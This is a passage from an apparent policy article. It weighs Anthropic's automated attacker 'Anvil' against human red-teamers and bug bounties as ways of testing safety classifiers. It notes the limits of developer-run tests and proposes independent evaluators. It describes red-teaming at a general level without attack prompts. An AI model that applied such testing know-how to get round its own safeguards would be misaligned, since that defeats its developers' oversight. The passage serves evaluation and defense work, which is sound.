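Anvil also tests for what Anthropic tells it to. It had eight questions about biological weapons, and a perfect score on those wouldn't show whether the written rules leave out a dangerous topic or the classifier blocks nurses' questions. Jessamyn West typed sentences about race and sexual orientation into Perspective without working from anyone's list. Useful testers can come from unexpected places, too. According to Kahn, a lawyer from Melbourne performed best in Gray Swan's original contest.

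Automating the attacks doesn't make the test independent of the developer. Anthropic built both the attacker and the classifier, and it decides which results to publish. To its credit, it published results that were fairly unflattering to its classifiers, but another company might not. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the test with an ordinary Claude account, because when Anthropic left the safeguards on for the attacking model, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, most at the first request. The blocking makes misuse harder, but it also means an independent tester needs special access.

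The evidence supports automating most of the repetitive work on known questions and keeping outsiders for open-ended testing and for checking the developer's claims. Cutting the bounties now would be premature, and outside reports would fall whether or not the classifiers had improved. Anthropic still lists bug bounties among the protections it plans to maintain or improve.

By 15 December, it also intends to propose how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. These evaluators could run Anvil themselves on the old and new classifiers, using questions that Anthropic hasn't seen.
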